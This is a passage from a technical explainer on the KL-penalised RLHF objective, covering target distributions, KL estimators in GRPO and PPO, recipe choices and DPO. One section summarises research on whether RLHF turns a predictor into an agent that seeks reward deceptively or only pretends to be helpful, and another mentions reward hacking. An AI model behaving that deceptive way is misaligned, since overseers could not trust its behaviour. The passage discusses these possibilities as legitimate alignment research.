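| Near zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.00 | 2 |

(For the first row, J leaves out the penalty, which vanishes as the target approaches the reference model.)

B and C have the same reward, so B remains twice as probable as C at every β above zero. At β = 1, B is the most probable reply because D's extra point of reward does not make up for its rarity under the reference model. D overtakes B once β falls below 0.56. Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 doubles the average reward but multiplies the KL divergence by eleven.

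A policy that always replies D has a KL divergence of ln 20 ≈ 3.00 from the reference model. At β = 1 its J is 2 − 3.00 = −1.00, far below the untrained reference model's. At β = 0.25 its J is 1.25, only 0.04 below the maximum. With a weak penalty, a policy that has collapsed to a single reply can score almost as well as the target.

At the target distribution, every reply has the same reward after the penalty, r(y) − β ln( q(y) / π_ref(y) ). For β = 1 this common value is 0.74. D's probability has grown 3.5-fold, so the penalty subtracts 1.26 from its reward of 2. A's probability has roughly halved, so the same term adds 0.74 to its reward of zero. Because the two values are equal, moving a little more probability from A to D would no longer raise J.

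Dymetman also describes the target as the policy closest to the reference model among all policies with the same average reward. In the toy example, no policy with an average reward of 0.94 has a KL below 0.20. Choosing β therefore amounts to choosing the target's average reward.

### Why the target is hard to sample

The target is an energy-based model. The name comes from physics, where exp(−energy/temperature) gives the relative probability of a state. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) treats the reward as negative energy and the reference model as the base measure that the reward reweights. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) ask why we need to train anything if we have a formula for the optimal policy.

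The formula is hard to apply directly because it covers whole replies, while a language model writes one token at a time. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves that the penalty splits into a sum of per-token divergences, like the KL in pretraining, but on prefixes that the policy wrote. But the reward usually arrives only when the reply is complete, so the right probability for the first token depends on everything that could follow it.

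For a partial reply s, define its soft value as

V(s) = β ln Σ π_ref(continuation | s) exp( r(s + continuation) / β )

where the sum runs over every way of finishing the reply. For a complete reply V is simply the reward, and for the empty reply it is β ln Z. Grouping the continuations by their first token v gives the soft Bellman equation and, from it, the target's next-token probabilities:

V(s) = β ln Σ_v π_ref(v | s) exp( V(s + v) / β )

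target(v | s) = π_ref(v | s) exp( (V(s + v) − V(s)) / β )

In the ordinary Bellman equation of reinforcement learning, the value of a state depends on the best available action. The soft version replaces the maximum over actions with the logarithm of an average of exponentials. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that this expression approaches the maximum as the penalty strength β goes to zero. When β is very large, the value V is close to the average reward of the continuations.

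Suppose the reference model starts a reply with X 60 percent of the time and with Y 40 percent. Every continuation of X earns a reward of 1. After Y, 10 percent of the reference model's continuations earn 3 and the rest earn 0. The average reward after Y is 0.3, but at β = 1 its soft value is ln(0.9 + 0.1 × 20.1) = 1.07, slightly above X's value of 1. The target therefore starts with Y 42 percent of the time. Using average rewards instead would give 25 percent. Y's soft value is higher than its average reward because, after Y, the target assigns 69 percent probability to the continuations that earn 3.

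Computing these values exactly would require working backwards from every complete reply, and any real prompt has far too many possible replies for that. Some sampling methods don't need the normaliser, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, which changes a draft step by step. But they are slow, and Blondel and colleagues point out that their samples are not exact or independent because nobody runs them to convergence.

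RLHF instead trains a next-token model to approximate the target, which Blondel and colleagues describe as distilling an energy-based model into an autoregressive one. They prove that the next-token format allows an exact match. For replies of bounded length, every assignment of rewards to tokens corresponds to exactly one set of next-token scores that gives the same distribution. If all of a network's scores are within ε of the correct ones, the forward KL from the target to the network is at most 2Tε, where T is the maximum length in tokens. For 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.0001, the bound is 0.2 nats.

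Blondel and colleagues ran experiments with vocabularies and lengths small enough to compute the normaliser exactly. A network that scored whole sequences and one that predicted next tokens reached the same minimum loss on the same data, as the theory predicts. This supports the mathematics but is little evidence about large models. The theorem treats the scores as a table with an entry for every possible context, and a compact network may be unable to represent that table, as in Lin and colleagues' satisfiability example. Blondel and colleagues also concede that a next-token network has to learn a harder function, since each score must include an estimate of the value of all possible continuations.

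Some training methods use the soft Bellman equation directly. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025), for example, treats the network's own token scores as estimates of the values in that equation and trains them to be consistent with the rewards.

### From control theory to InstructGPT

The objective comes from control theory. Dymetman traces it to work by Hilbert Kappen in 2005 and Emanuel Todorov in 2007. They considered a system with passive dynamics, meaning how it moves without intervention, and penalized the controller for the KL divergence between the controlled and passive motion. In RLHF, the reference model takes the place of the passive dynamics.

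The attraction of this charge was computational. If z(s) stands for exp(V(s)/β), the soft Bellman equation becomes

z(s) = Σ_v π_ref(v | s) z(s + v)

which is a plain weighted average. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes how this linear form reduces optimal control to an eigenvalue problem. For a robot with a few thousand possible states, a computer can solve that directly. The number of partial replies is far too large, so language modellers kept the objective and lost the convenient solution.

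Natasha Jaques and colleagues applied KL control to neural sequence models in *Sequence Tutor* (2016). They trained a recurrent network on melodies, then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of music theory while the penalty kept it close to the original network. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues combined the penalty with a reward learned from human comparisons in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Their policy was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Before fine-tuning, they divided its output scores by a temperature below one to improve the samples, so the penalty measured distance from a sharpened GPT-2.

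If the reference model is uniform, giving all replies the same probability, the KL penalty equals a constant minus the policy's entropy. The objective is then that of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for being unpredictable. That can be useful for a robot exploring its surroundings. A uniform reference would be a poor choice for text, because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish, and each would get the same probability as a reply in English.

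OpenAI's InstructGPT added a further term to the objective:

average over prompts of J(π_θ) + γ × average over pretraining texts of ln π_θ(x)

The second average is the log-likelihood from pretraining, and γ sets its weight. OpenAI added this term because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension. With γ = 27.8 and β = 0.02, the term reduced these declines. Increasing β a hundredfold instead did not eliminate the declines on two of the tests.

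By the two identities, optimising this mixed objective minimises β times the reverse KL from the policy to the target, plus γ times the forward KL from the pretraining data to the policy. The two divergences mostly concern different contexts, since few web pages contain the prompts that users send. A model that could set its distribution separately in every context could therefore nearly minimise both. They conflict mainly because the same parameters determine the model's behaviour in all contexts, so a change that improves replies to prompts can damage predictions elsewhere. The KL penalty measures change only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, so it can miss this damage.

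### Right-or-wrong rewards

In RLVR, the reward is typically 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that A, B and C are now correct and D is wrong. Without a penalty, every policy that never replies D has an average reward of 1. A policy that always replies A therefore does as well as the filtered model, which is the reference model conditioned on a correct reply.

The penalty breaks the tie in favor of the filtered model. If c is the probability that the reference model replies correctly, the filtered model's KL from the reference is −ln c, and Dymetman proves that every other fully correct policy has a larger KL. Here c = 0.95, so the filtered model's KL is 0.05, compared with 0.69 for the policy that always replies A. The filtered model's J is therefore higher by 0.64β. At β = 0.01 this difference is less than 0.007, which noise in training could easily hide.

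With only two reward values, the target has a simple form. It multiplies the probability of every correct reply by the same factor, so the correct replies keep their relative probabilities. Their total probability is

μ = c exp(1/β) / ( c exp(1/β) + 1 − c )

and the target is a mixture of the filtered model, with weight μ, and the reference model conditioned on a wrong reply, with weight 1 − μ. In the toy example, D's probability falls from 0.05 to 0.019 at β = 1 and to 0.001 at β = 0.25. As β goes to zero, μ goes to one and the target tends to the filtered model.

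The KL divergence between the filtered model and the target depends on the direction in which it is measured. On correct replies, the filtered model's probability is always 1/μ times the target's, so the forward KL from the filtered model to the target is −ln μ. This is 0.019 at β = 1 and 0.001 at β = 0.25, and it approaches zero as β does. In the other direction, the divergence is infinite for every β above zero, because the target still assigns D some probability and the filtered model assigns it none.

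For the same reason, training cannot skip the limit and minimise reverse KL to the filtered model directly. The divergence grows towards infinity gradually as β shrinks. For example, if a policy replies D one time in a hundred and otherwise copies the filtered model, its reverse KL to the target is 0.014 at β = 0.25 and 0.97 at β = 0.01, and from there it grows in proportion to 1/β. At small β, the objective therefore depends almost entirely on how often the policy replies wrongly, rather than on how it divides its probability among the correct replies. Dymetman argues that if the network cannot represent the target, this pressure can drive it towards a few correct replies. Forward KL to the filtered model stays finite, so it can still serve as a training objective.

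Dymetman also recommends describing the target by μ, the share of correct replies, since β has no obvious meaning on its own. Solving the formula above for β gives

1/β = ln( μ / (1 − μ) ) + ln( (1 − c) / c )

For 90 percent of replies to be right, β must be about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10 percent of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. If the reference model is already right 90 percent of the time, β is infinite, since no change is needed. Two experiments with the same β therefore have different target accuracies if their starting models differ in accuracy. Developers could instead estimate the reference model's accuracy, c, from a batch of checked samples and choose β to reach the accuracy they want.

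The same formula applies to prompts of different difficulty for one model. At β = 0.23, the target accuracy is 99 percent on a prompt that the reference model answers correctly half the time, but only 7.5 percent on one that it answers correctly once in a thousand attempts. Even if training reached the exact optimum with a perfect check, the model would still be wrong on most attempts at its hardest problems.

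### The reference model as a prior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence under it, then rescales. The target has the same form, and Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF is best understood as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence that the reward provides, and the target is the posterior.

To make this precise, they define an event O, "the policy is optimal", whose probability given a reply y is exp(r(y)), with β absorbed into r. A probability can't exceed one, so no reward may be positive. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the toy example meets this condition and leaves the target unchanged. At β = 1, O then has probability 0.14 given A, 0.37 given B or C, and 1 given D. Someone who knew the reference model's probabilities and learned that O had occurred would assign A, B, C and D probabilities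 of 0.24, 0.39, 0.19 and 0.18.

In this notation, J is a lower bound on the log-probability of O, and the gap between them is the reverse KL to the target. Raising such a bound is variational inference, a standard method for approximating an intractable posterior.

This reading divides fine-tuning into two problems, choosing a distribution that expresses the desired behaviour and approximating that distribution. If a model behaves badly, the target may have been wrong or the approximation poor, and the remedies differ. This reading also groups training with methods that leave the model unchanged, such as discarding unacceptable replies and sampling again. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) shows that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching, which also allows other targets and divergences.

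Korbak and colleagues give another argument against treating RLHF as reinforcement learning. Maximising reward without a divergence penalty makes models degenerate, whereas a method that minimises forward KL to a target, and so isn't reinforcement learning, works about as well as RLHF. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. The comparison supports this conclusion, but neither requires a Bayesian interpretation of the target. The target can also be described as the distribution closest to the reference model among those with a given average reward, which involves no event, prior or evidence.

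The likelihood is the weakest part of the analogy. Nobody observes O, which has no definition apart from the reward. Subtracting 5 from the rewards instead of 2 would make O about twenty times less probable and change nothing else. Conditioning on an event that people could observe gives a different posterior. Suppose an annotator compares a reply from the reference model with a rival whose reward is 2, and prefers the reply. Under Bradley–Terry, this happens with probability 0.12 for A, 0.27 for B and C, and 0.50 for D. The posterior probabilities are then 0.29, 0.39, 0.20 and 0.12, so D is less probable than under the target. The two distributions would agree only if the rival were so good that annotators would hardly ever prefer another reply.

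The strength of the evidence is also arbitrary. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood determines how far an observation should change the prior. In RLHF, developers set this strength by choosing β. Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 is like counting the same evidence four times, and InstructGPT's value of 0.02 is like counting it fifty times. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on how to choose settings such as β. The view is therefore useful for describing the optimum, but it doesn't show that the optimum is what anyone ought to believe or want.

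### RLHF as conditioning a predictor

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a pretrained model as a predictor of the text that the world produces, so that a prompt acts as a condition and the model predicts what would follow it. The paper's "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that a model remains such a predictor after RLHF, with an additional condition built in. The alternative is that RLHF turns it into an agent that chooses its outputs to obtain high reward, perhaps deceptively. If the hypothesis is true, developers can look for a safe condition and design a reward that imposes it, but changing the condition gives no such protection if the model is an agent. Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

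Interpreting the target distribution as the original model conditioned on an event works best when the reward is binary. For example, suppose a model predicts camera images and gets a reward of 1 if a cat is in the frame and 0 otherwise. As the KL penalty coefficient β goes to zero, the target becomes the original model conditioned on a cat being in the frame.

Graded rewards are harder to interpret as conditions. If people rate images for beauty, the trained model might predict a more beautiful world or the work of someone who wants the raters' approval. A reward for helpfulness could lead the model to predict a helpful AI or an AI that pretends to be helpful. Both could earn the same reward in training but lead to different behaviour afterwards.

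Hubinger and colleagues suggest reducing the ambiguity by having people estimate the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. At β = 1, exp(r) is then a real likelihood, and the target is the reference model conditioned on the property, to the extent that the estimates are right. If people think reply A has a 30 percent chance of being inoffensive and D has a 90 percent chance, conditioning triples D's odds relative to A. The match depends on β, since β = 0.5 would square the probabilities, as if two independent checks had both succeeded. The method leaves open whether the network predicts inoffensive text or text that seems inoffensive to the people who made the estimates.

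They describe two ways in which training might turn a predictor into an agent. A model that predicts people well must represent how they pursue goals, and training could repurpose that representation to choose the model's own outputs. Alternatively, the condition that RLHF imposes could be so complicated that the network can more easily represent a simple goal and the ability to work out what earns reward. They suggest a KL penalty or alternating RLHF with pretraining to guard against the first, because the network would then have to remain good at prediction in general. InstructGPT's extra term has that effect, although OpenAI added it for a different reason.

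The identity for J cannot show whether the hypothesis is true, because it concerns probabilities on the training prompts and the hypothesis is about how the model behaves elsewhere. A predictor and an agent could assign exactly the same probabilities to every reply to the training prompts. The reference model in RLHF has also usually gone through supervised fine-tuning on replies that developers selected, so even before RLHF it no longer simply predicts text as it occurs in the world.

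### The optimum and the trained policy

The target depends only on the reference model, the reward and β, so these three also determine the KL at the optimum. For the toy prompt at β = 1, this KL is 0.20 for every random seed. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL values, so at least some of their policies cannot have been at the optimum. Their model was small and trained in 2019, but comparing the final KL across seeds is a simple test that applies to any run.

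InstructGPT used β = 0.02. At that value, a reward gap of 1 between two replies, which corresponds to a 73 percent preference, multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring reply over the other by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. The exact target distribution would put almost all its probability on the highest-scoring replies, even those that the reference model would almost never produce. A reply's reward can raise its probability only after the policy samples that reply, so a training run of realistic length will stop far short of this target.

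Dymetman distinguishes two reasons why a policy may miss its target. The network may be unable to represent the target, in which case the identity still determines which of the available policies is best. Or the optimiser may fail to find that best policy, in which case the identity gives only how far J is from its maximum. Many developers also limit how much the policy changes by stopping training early instead of relying on the penalty. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that the equivalence with Bayesian inference still holds in theory with early stopping, though they suspect that it makes little difference in practice.

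One measured regularity does fit the target. Korbak and colleagues cite the finding by Bai and colleagues that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL during RLHF, and say that the Bayesian view does not yet explain it. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The target's average reward is then higher than the reference model's by s²/β, and its KL is s²/(2β²), so

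gain in reward = s × √(2 KL)

With s = 1, for example, the gain is 1 at a KL of 0.5 and 2 at a KL of 2. A run that passed close to the targets for smaller and smaller β would follow this line. The formula also gives the largest possible gain at each KL, and a run that always achieved half that gain would also produce a straight line, with half the slope. A straight line alone is therefore weak evidence that training follows the targets. A stronger test would compare the slope with the spread of rewards under the reference model.

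## Optimising the objective from samples

The objective J is a sum over every possible reply, so a training program cannot compute it or its gradient exactly for a real prompt. Instead, the program draws a few replies from the current policy and uses them to estimate how to change the parameters.

### One policy-gradient update

Leave the penalty aside for now. The average reward is Σ π_θ(y) r(y). The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

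∇ E[r] = Σ π_θ(y) r(y) ∇ ln π_θ(y)

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own replies, so the program can estimate it from a sample. It draws replies, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. The program needs only the value of the reward, so the reward can come from a reward model, a test suite or a person.

Most implementations first subtract a baseline from every reward, and the difference is called the advantage. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy. It doesn't change the estimate's average, because the probabilities add up to one and so the average of ∇ ln π_θ(y) is zero.

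Suppose the policy still equals the reference model on the toy prompt, and four draws give A, A, B and D, with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 2. If the baseline is their mean, 0.75, the advantages are −0.75, −0.75, 0.25 and 1.25. This step makes A less likely and B and D more likely. However, 81 percent of four-draw batches contain no D. The exact gradient with respect to a reply's score is π_θ(y) times the difference between its reward and the average reward under the policy. This gradient is 0.135 for B and 0.073 for D. D has the higher reward, but its score rises more slowly because the policy samples it a sixth as often as B.

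### What PPO and GRPO add

Writing replies is slow, so developers often draw a large batch and take several steps on it. After the first step, the remaining replies come from an outdated policy, π_old. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage A by the ratio ρ = π_θ/π_old, and it limits how far one batch can move the policy:

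min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage contributes no further gradient once its probability has risen by 20 percent. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens up to that point, but the product of a thousand ratios of 1.01 is about 21,000. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that using only the token's own ratio greatly reduces the variance but introduces some bias.

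PPO's baseline comes from a second network that predicts the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, doesn't use that network. It samples a group of replies to each prompt, often 16, and calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the reply's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 replies are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage.

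If all the replies in a group score the same, every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) points out that any KL penalty then acts alone and pulls the policy back towards the reference model. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards such groups and samples more. It also raises the upper clipping limit to 0.28, because at 0.2 a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 per batch, while a token at 0.9 is practically unrestricted. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found a bias in GRPO that can make wrong replies progressively longer. GRPO divides each reply's loss by the reply's length, which reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong reply. The paper calls its corrected version Dr. GRPO.

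### Estimating the penalty

The KL penalty is also an average over the policy's replies, so the program can estimate it from the same draws. Let w = π_ref(y)/π_θ(y). Three estimators are in common use, largely because of a blog post by John Schulman, then at OpenAI:

k1 = −ln w  k2 = (ln w)²/2  k3 = w − 1 − ln w

The table gives their values when the policy has reached the toy target for β = 1, where the true KL is 0.199.

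| Reply | Policy | w | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 2.09 | −0.74 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.18 | 0.28 | 1.26 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Average | | | 0.199 | 0.226 | 0.199 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The average of k1 is the KL by definition, but single values vary widely and can be negative. k3 adds the term w − 1, which averages zero under the policy and is high where k1 is low, so it cancels much of the noise. Here k1 needs more than nine times as many replies as k3 for the same precision. k2 is also less noisy than k1 but slightly biased. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 possible replies. k2 was more accurate than k1 with few samples but less accurate with many because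 of its bias.

k3 loses its advantage when the policy makes an output much less likely than it was under the reference model. At w = 1,000, k1 is −6.9 and k3 is 992. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) encountered this problem when computing w for whole replies instead of single tokens, and switched to k2.

### Differentiating the estimate

GRPO adds the estimate to its loss and differentiates it. Tang and Munos show that this generally gives the wrong gradient, even when the estimate itself is unbiased. The KL depends on the parameters in two ways, because a change in the policy alters both the estimate for each reply and how often each reply comes up. For an unbiased estimator k,

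∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k ∇ ln π_θ]

By the time the program differentiates the loss, the replies are fixed, so it gets only the first term. On fresh samples, the three estimators then behave as follows:

- The gradient of k1 is ∇ ln π_θ, which averages zero. The penalty has no effect except to add noise.
- The gradient of k2 is k1 ∇ ln π_θ. Its average is the second term of the formula for k1, and since the first term for k1 is zero, this is the exact gradient of the reverse KL, KL(π_θ || π_ref).
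- The gradient of k3 is (1 − w) ∇ ln π_θ. The 1 contributes nothing on average, and weighting by w turns an average over the policy's replies into one over the reference model's. What remains is the gradient of KL(π_ref || π_θ), the forward KL with the reference model as the target.

So the biased estimator gives the correct gradient, while the estimator that best estimates the divergence's value gives the gradient of a different divergence. Tang and Munos, who use the names "forward" and "reverse" the other way round, add that k3's restraining effect is accidental. Multiplying its noise-reducing term, w − 1, by any constant leaves the average value correct but scales the strength of the penalty by that constant.

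The forward and reverse KL have different optima when combined with a reward. With k3 in the loss, the optimal policy is π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

| Toy prompt | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Optimum with k3 in the loss, β = 1 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Target, β = 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.856 |
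| Optimum with k3 in the loss, β = 0.25 | 0.062 | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.827 |

At β = 1, D is twice as likely as it should be. At β = 0.25, the main difference is in A, which keeps a probability of 6 percent instead of 0.3 percent, because the forward KL heavily penalises a policy that assigns very little probability to an output the reference model often produces.

### Putting the penalty in the reward

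The older method, which InstructGPT used, subtracts β times k1 from the reward and treats the result as a constant when differentiating. The policy-gradient update then supplies the second term of the formula, E[k ∇ ln π_θ], which is the entire gradient for k1.

This placement fails badly with k3. In the toy example, the policy gives A less than half its reference probability, so a penalty should make A more likely. k1 does this by giving A a bonus of 0.74. But k3 is positive whether the policy has raised or lowered an outcome's probability, and it makes A even less likely because A's penalty of 0.35 is above the average of 0.20.

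One can also correct k3's gradient within the loss. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies k3 by the ratio π_θ/π_old. On fresh samples the ratio equals one, so the value does not change, but differentiating the ratio restores the missing term. The gradient becomes the ratio times k1 ∇ ln π_θ. For a token with w = 1,000, plain k3 pushes the log-probability up with a weight of 999, while the corrected version uses a weight of 6.9. According to the DeepSeek report, such large weights produce noisy updates that accumulate and make training unstable. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proposes a hybrid that reports k3's value but uses k2's gradient, and *Towards Transparent RAG* (2025) replaces k3 with k2.

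### A penalty per token and a penalty per reply

GRPO and related methods compute the penalty separately at each token. These penalties add up to the KL over whole replies, but their gradients do not add up to the gradient of that KL, because each token is also part of the prefix for all later tokens. In the full gradient, which Tang and Munos derive, each token's ∇ ln π_θ is multiplied by the sum of k1 over that token and all later ones. In the gradient of a per-token loss, even with k2 or corrected k3, it is multiplied only by that token's k1.

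In the earlier example with two opening tokens, X always earns a reward of 1 under the reference model, while Y earns 3 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. At β = 1, the target distribution starts with Y 42 percent of the time. If each continuation is a single token and the loss contains the exact reverse KL at each token, the trained policy starts with Y 66 percent of the time instead. After Y, the policy has shifted towards the continuations that earn 3, which raises its average reward there to 2.07 but adds a KL of 1.00. The per-token penalty applies this KL to the choice of the second token but not to the choice of Y.

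Subtracting the summed k1 from the reward of the whole reply avoids the problem. Using k1 in the reward is therefore equivalent to using k2 in the loss only for one-token replies, although *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, treats them as equivalent in general. With k3 in the loss, the per-token terms do not add up to the gradient of any standard divergence between whole replies.

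### Tests on language models

How much this matters depends on how far the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, and using k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at a given KL as using the correct gradient. When two distributions are close, their forward and reverse KL are nearly equal. They then distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into the smaller one by minimising reverse KL alone, starting with the two models far apart. Using k3 in the loss made little progress, the correct per-token gradient worked, and the gradient for whole replies worked faster.

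In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with a leave-one-out baseline, five replies per problem and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

| Configuration | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL over whole replies | Stable |
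| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in some runs |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

Of the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. Qwen trained this way at β = 0.05 was on average 6 percent more accurate, in relative terms, on two mathematics tests and 19 percent more accurate on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16 percent in mathematics and 4 percent in the sciences. Adding the estimate to both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the gradient. In a further test with Qwen, doing this with either k1 or k3 also beat using k3 in the loss alone.

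These results are good evidence against k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward, since the theory predicts both failures. The gap between the two stable configurations is harder to interpret because the same β restrains the policy by different amounts in each. Accuracy fell as β rose, so part of the gap could come from a weaker effective penalty in the more accurate one. Tang and Munos compared rewards at equal KL and found hardly any difference, though with a much smaller β. Shah and colleagues measured the entropy and forward KL of their models and concluded that neither explains the gap.

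In a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, training without a penalty did best. But it became unstable when Shah and colleagues let the replies lag 5, 10 or 20 updates behind the policy, as large training systems often do to save time. Using either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, with β = 0.005, prevented this instability. All four configurations have biased gradients on such stale replies, so the penalty can help even when its gradient is not exactly right.

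### What current recipes do

In November 2026, *What Broke & Why* still found k3 in the loss in nearly every GRPO implementation, and advised developers to move the penalty into the reward and record which estimator they use. Penalty strengths have fallen, from β = 0.04 in the original GRPO to 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared these two values. The model scored 0.7 to 2.4 points better with 0.001 on three of four measures, and with 0.04 it wrote long, often nonsensical replies for about 200 steps.

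DeepSeek-R1's training also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. If each round reached its optimum, the first would multiply the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), the second would multiply the result by the same factor, and after k rounds the policy would be at the target for β/k. On the toy prompt, four rounds at β = 1 would raise D from 0.05 to 0.86, the same as one round at β = 0.25. Resets therefore remove any fixed limit on how far the policy can move. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which gives this derivation, found that resets and a lower β produced similar scores from the reward model, but that the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The derivation can't account for this difference, so the result evidently depends on the path training takes as well as on the optimum.

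DeepSeek-V3.2 uses the corrected k3 estimator with a different penalty strength for each domain, and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still trains specialist models with GRPO but replaces the final round of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation. The final model writes replies, and training minimises a weighted sum of its reverse KL divergences from more than ten specialists. The KL is the whole objective, and estimates from one sampled token proved too noisy, so training computes the KL at each position by summing over the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

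DAPO and Dr. GRPO both drop the penalty. DAPO argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far, whereas a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. A check against a known answer also stays accurate however unusual the replies become, while a reward model may not, so one of the main reasons for the penalty no longer applies. DAPO reached 50 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, up from 30 percent for plain GRPO. The paper reports how much each of its other changes contributed to that gain, but does not measure the effect of removing the penalty.

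Later recipes also left out the divergence penalty, such as *UloRL* (2025) for very long replies. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) did so because two graphics processors did not have enough memory for both the policy and a reference model. *DeepTool* (2026) includes the k3 penalty in its objective but sets its coefficient β to 0.0, so a penalty that appears in a paper's formula was not necessarily used in training.

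Other experiments failed without a divergence penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training collapsed easily at β = 0 and that β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO models trained from scratch got worse over time when rewards were sparse, unless the loss included a penalty with a coefficient of 0.04. That penalty measured distance from the policy that generated the current batch, so it could not define a fixed target.

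At these strengths, the penalty hardly serves to define a target for training, even when the reference model is fixed. With a reward of 1 for correct replies and 0 for others, and β = 0.001, the distribution that maximises the objective has odds of a correct reply e^1000 times those of the reference model. The penalty more plausibly helps by damping noisy updates, which would explain why recipes with stale replies or sparse rewards need it more.

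### What remains when β is zero

Without a penalty, the objective is the average reward. When the reward is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one, this is the probability c of a correct reply, averaged over prompts. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which is approximately √(c(1 − c)) for large groups. This division changes the objective for each prompt from c to 2 arcsin √c. The gradient then weights a prompt that the policy answers correctly 1 percent of the time about five times as heavily as one it answers correctly half the time. Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so their objective remains the average reward.

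Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* that with this reward and no baseline or penalty, the policy-gradient loss equals the supervised fine-tuning loss on the policy's own correct replies. Unlike in ordinary fine-tuning, the policy keeps generating new training data as it improves.

The reference model now matters only as the starting point, and the training process determines which of the always-correct policies the model approaches. If replies A, B and C are correct and D is wrong, the exact gradient at the start raises the scores of A, B and C by 0.025, 0.015 and 0.0075. The most common correct reply therefore becomes more likely relative to the other correct replies from the first step, whereas the filtered model would keep their proportions fixed.

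## Reaching the target without reinforcement learning

Policy gradients are one way to reach the target distribution. Developers can also fit the policy directly to human comparisons, or leave the model unchanged and choose among its samples when it answers a prompt.

### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF starts from a reward and looks for the policy that is optimal for it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, went the other way. Taking the logarithm of the target formula and solving for the reward gives

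r(y) = β ln( target(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z

Every policy π_θ is therefore the exact optimum for some reward, namely β ln( π_θ(y) / π_ref(y) ) plus any constant. Rafailov and colleagues call this the policy's implicit reward. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, in which Z cancels:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β ln( π_θ(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − β ln( π_θ(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) )

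Here y_w is the reply the annotator chose and y_l is the one they rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises the average of −ln P over the comparisons. This is the reward model's loss with the policy in place of the reward network, so DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor any sampling during training.

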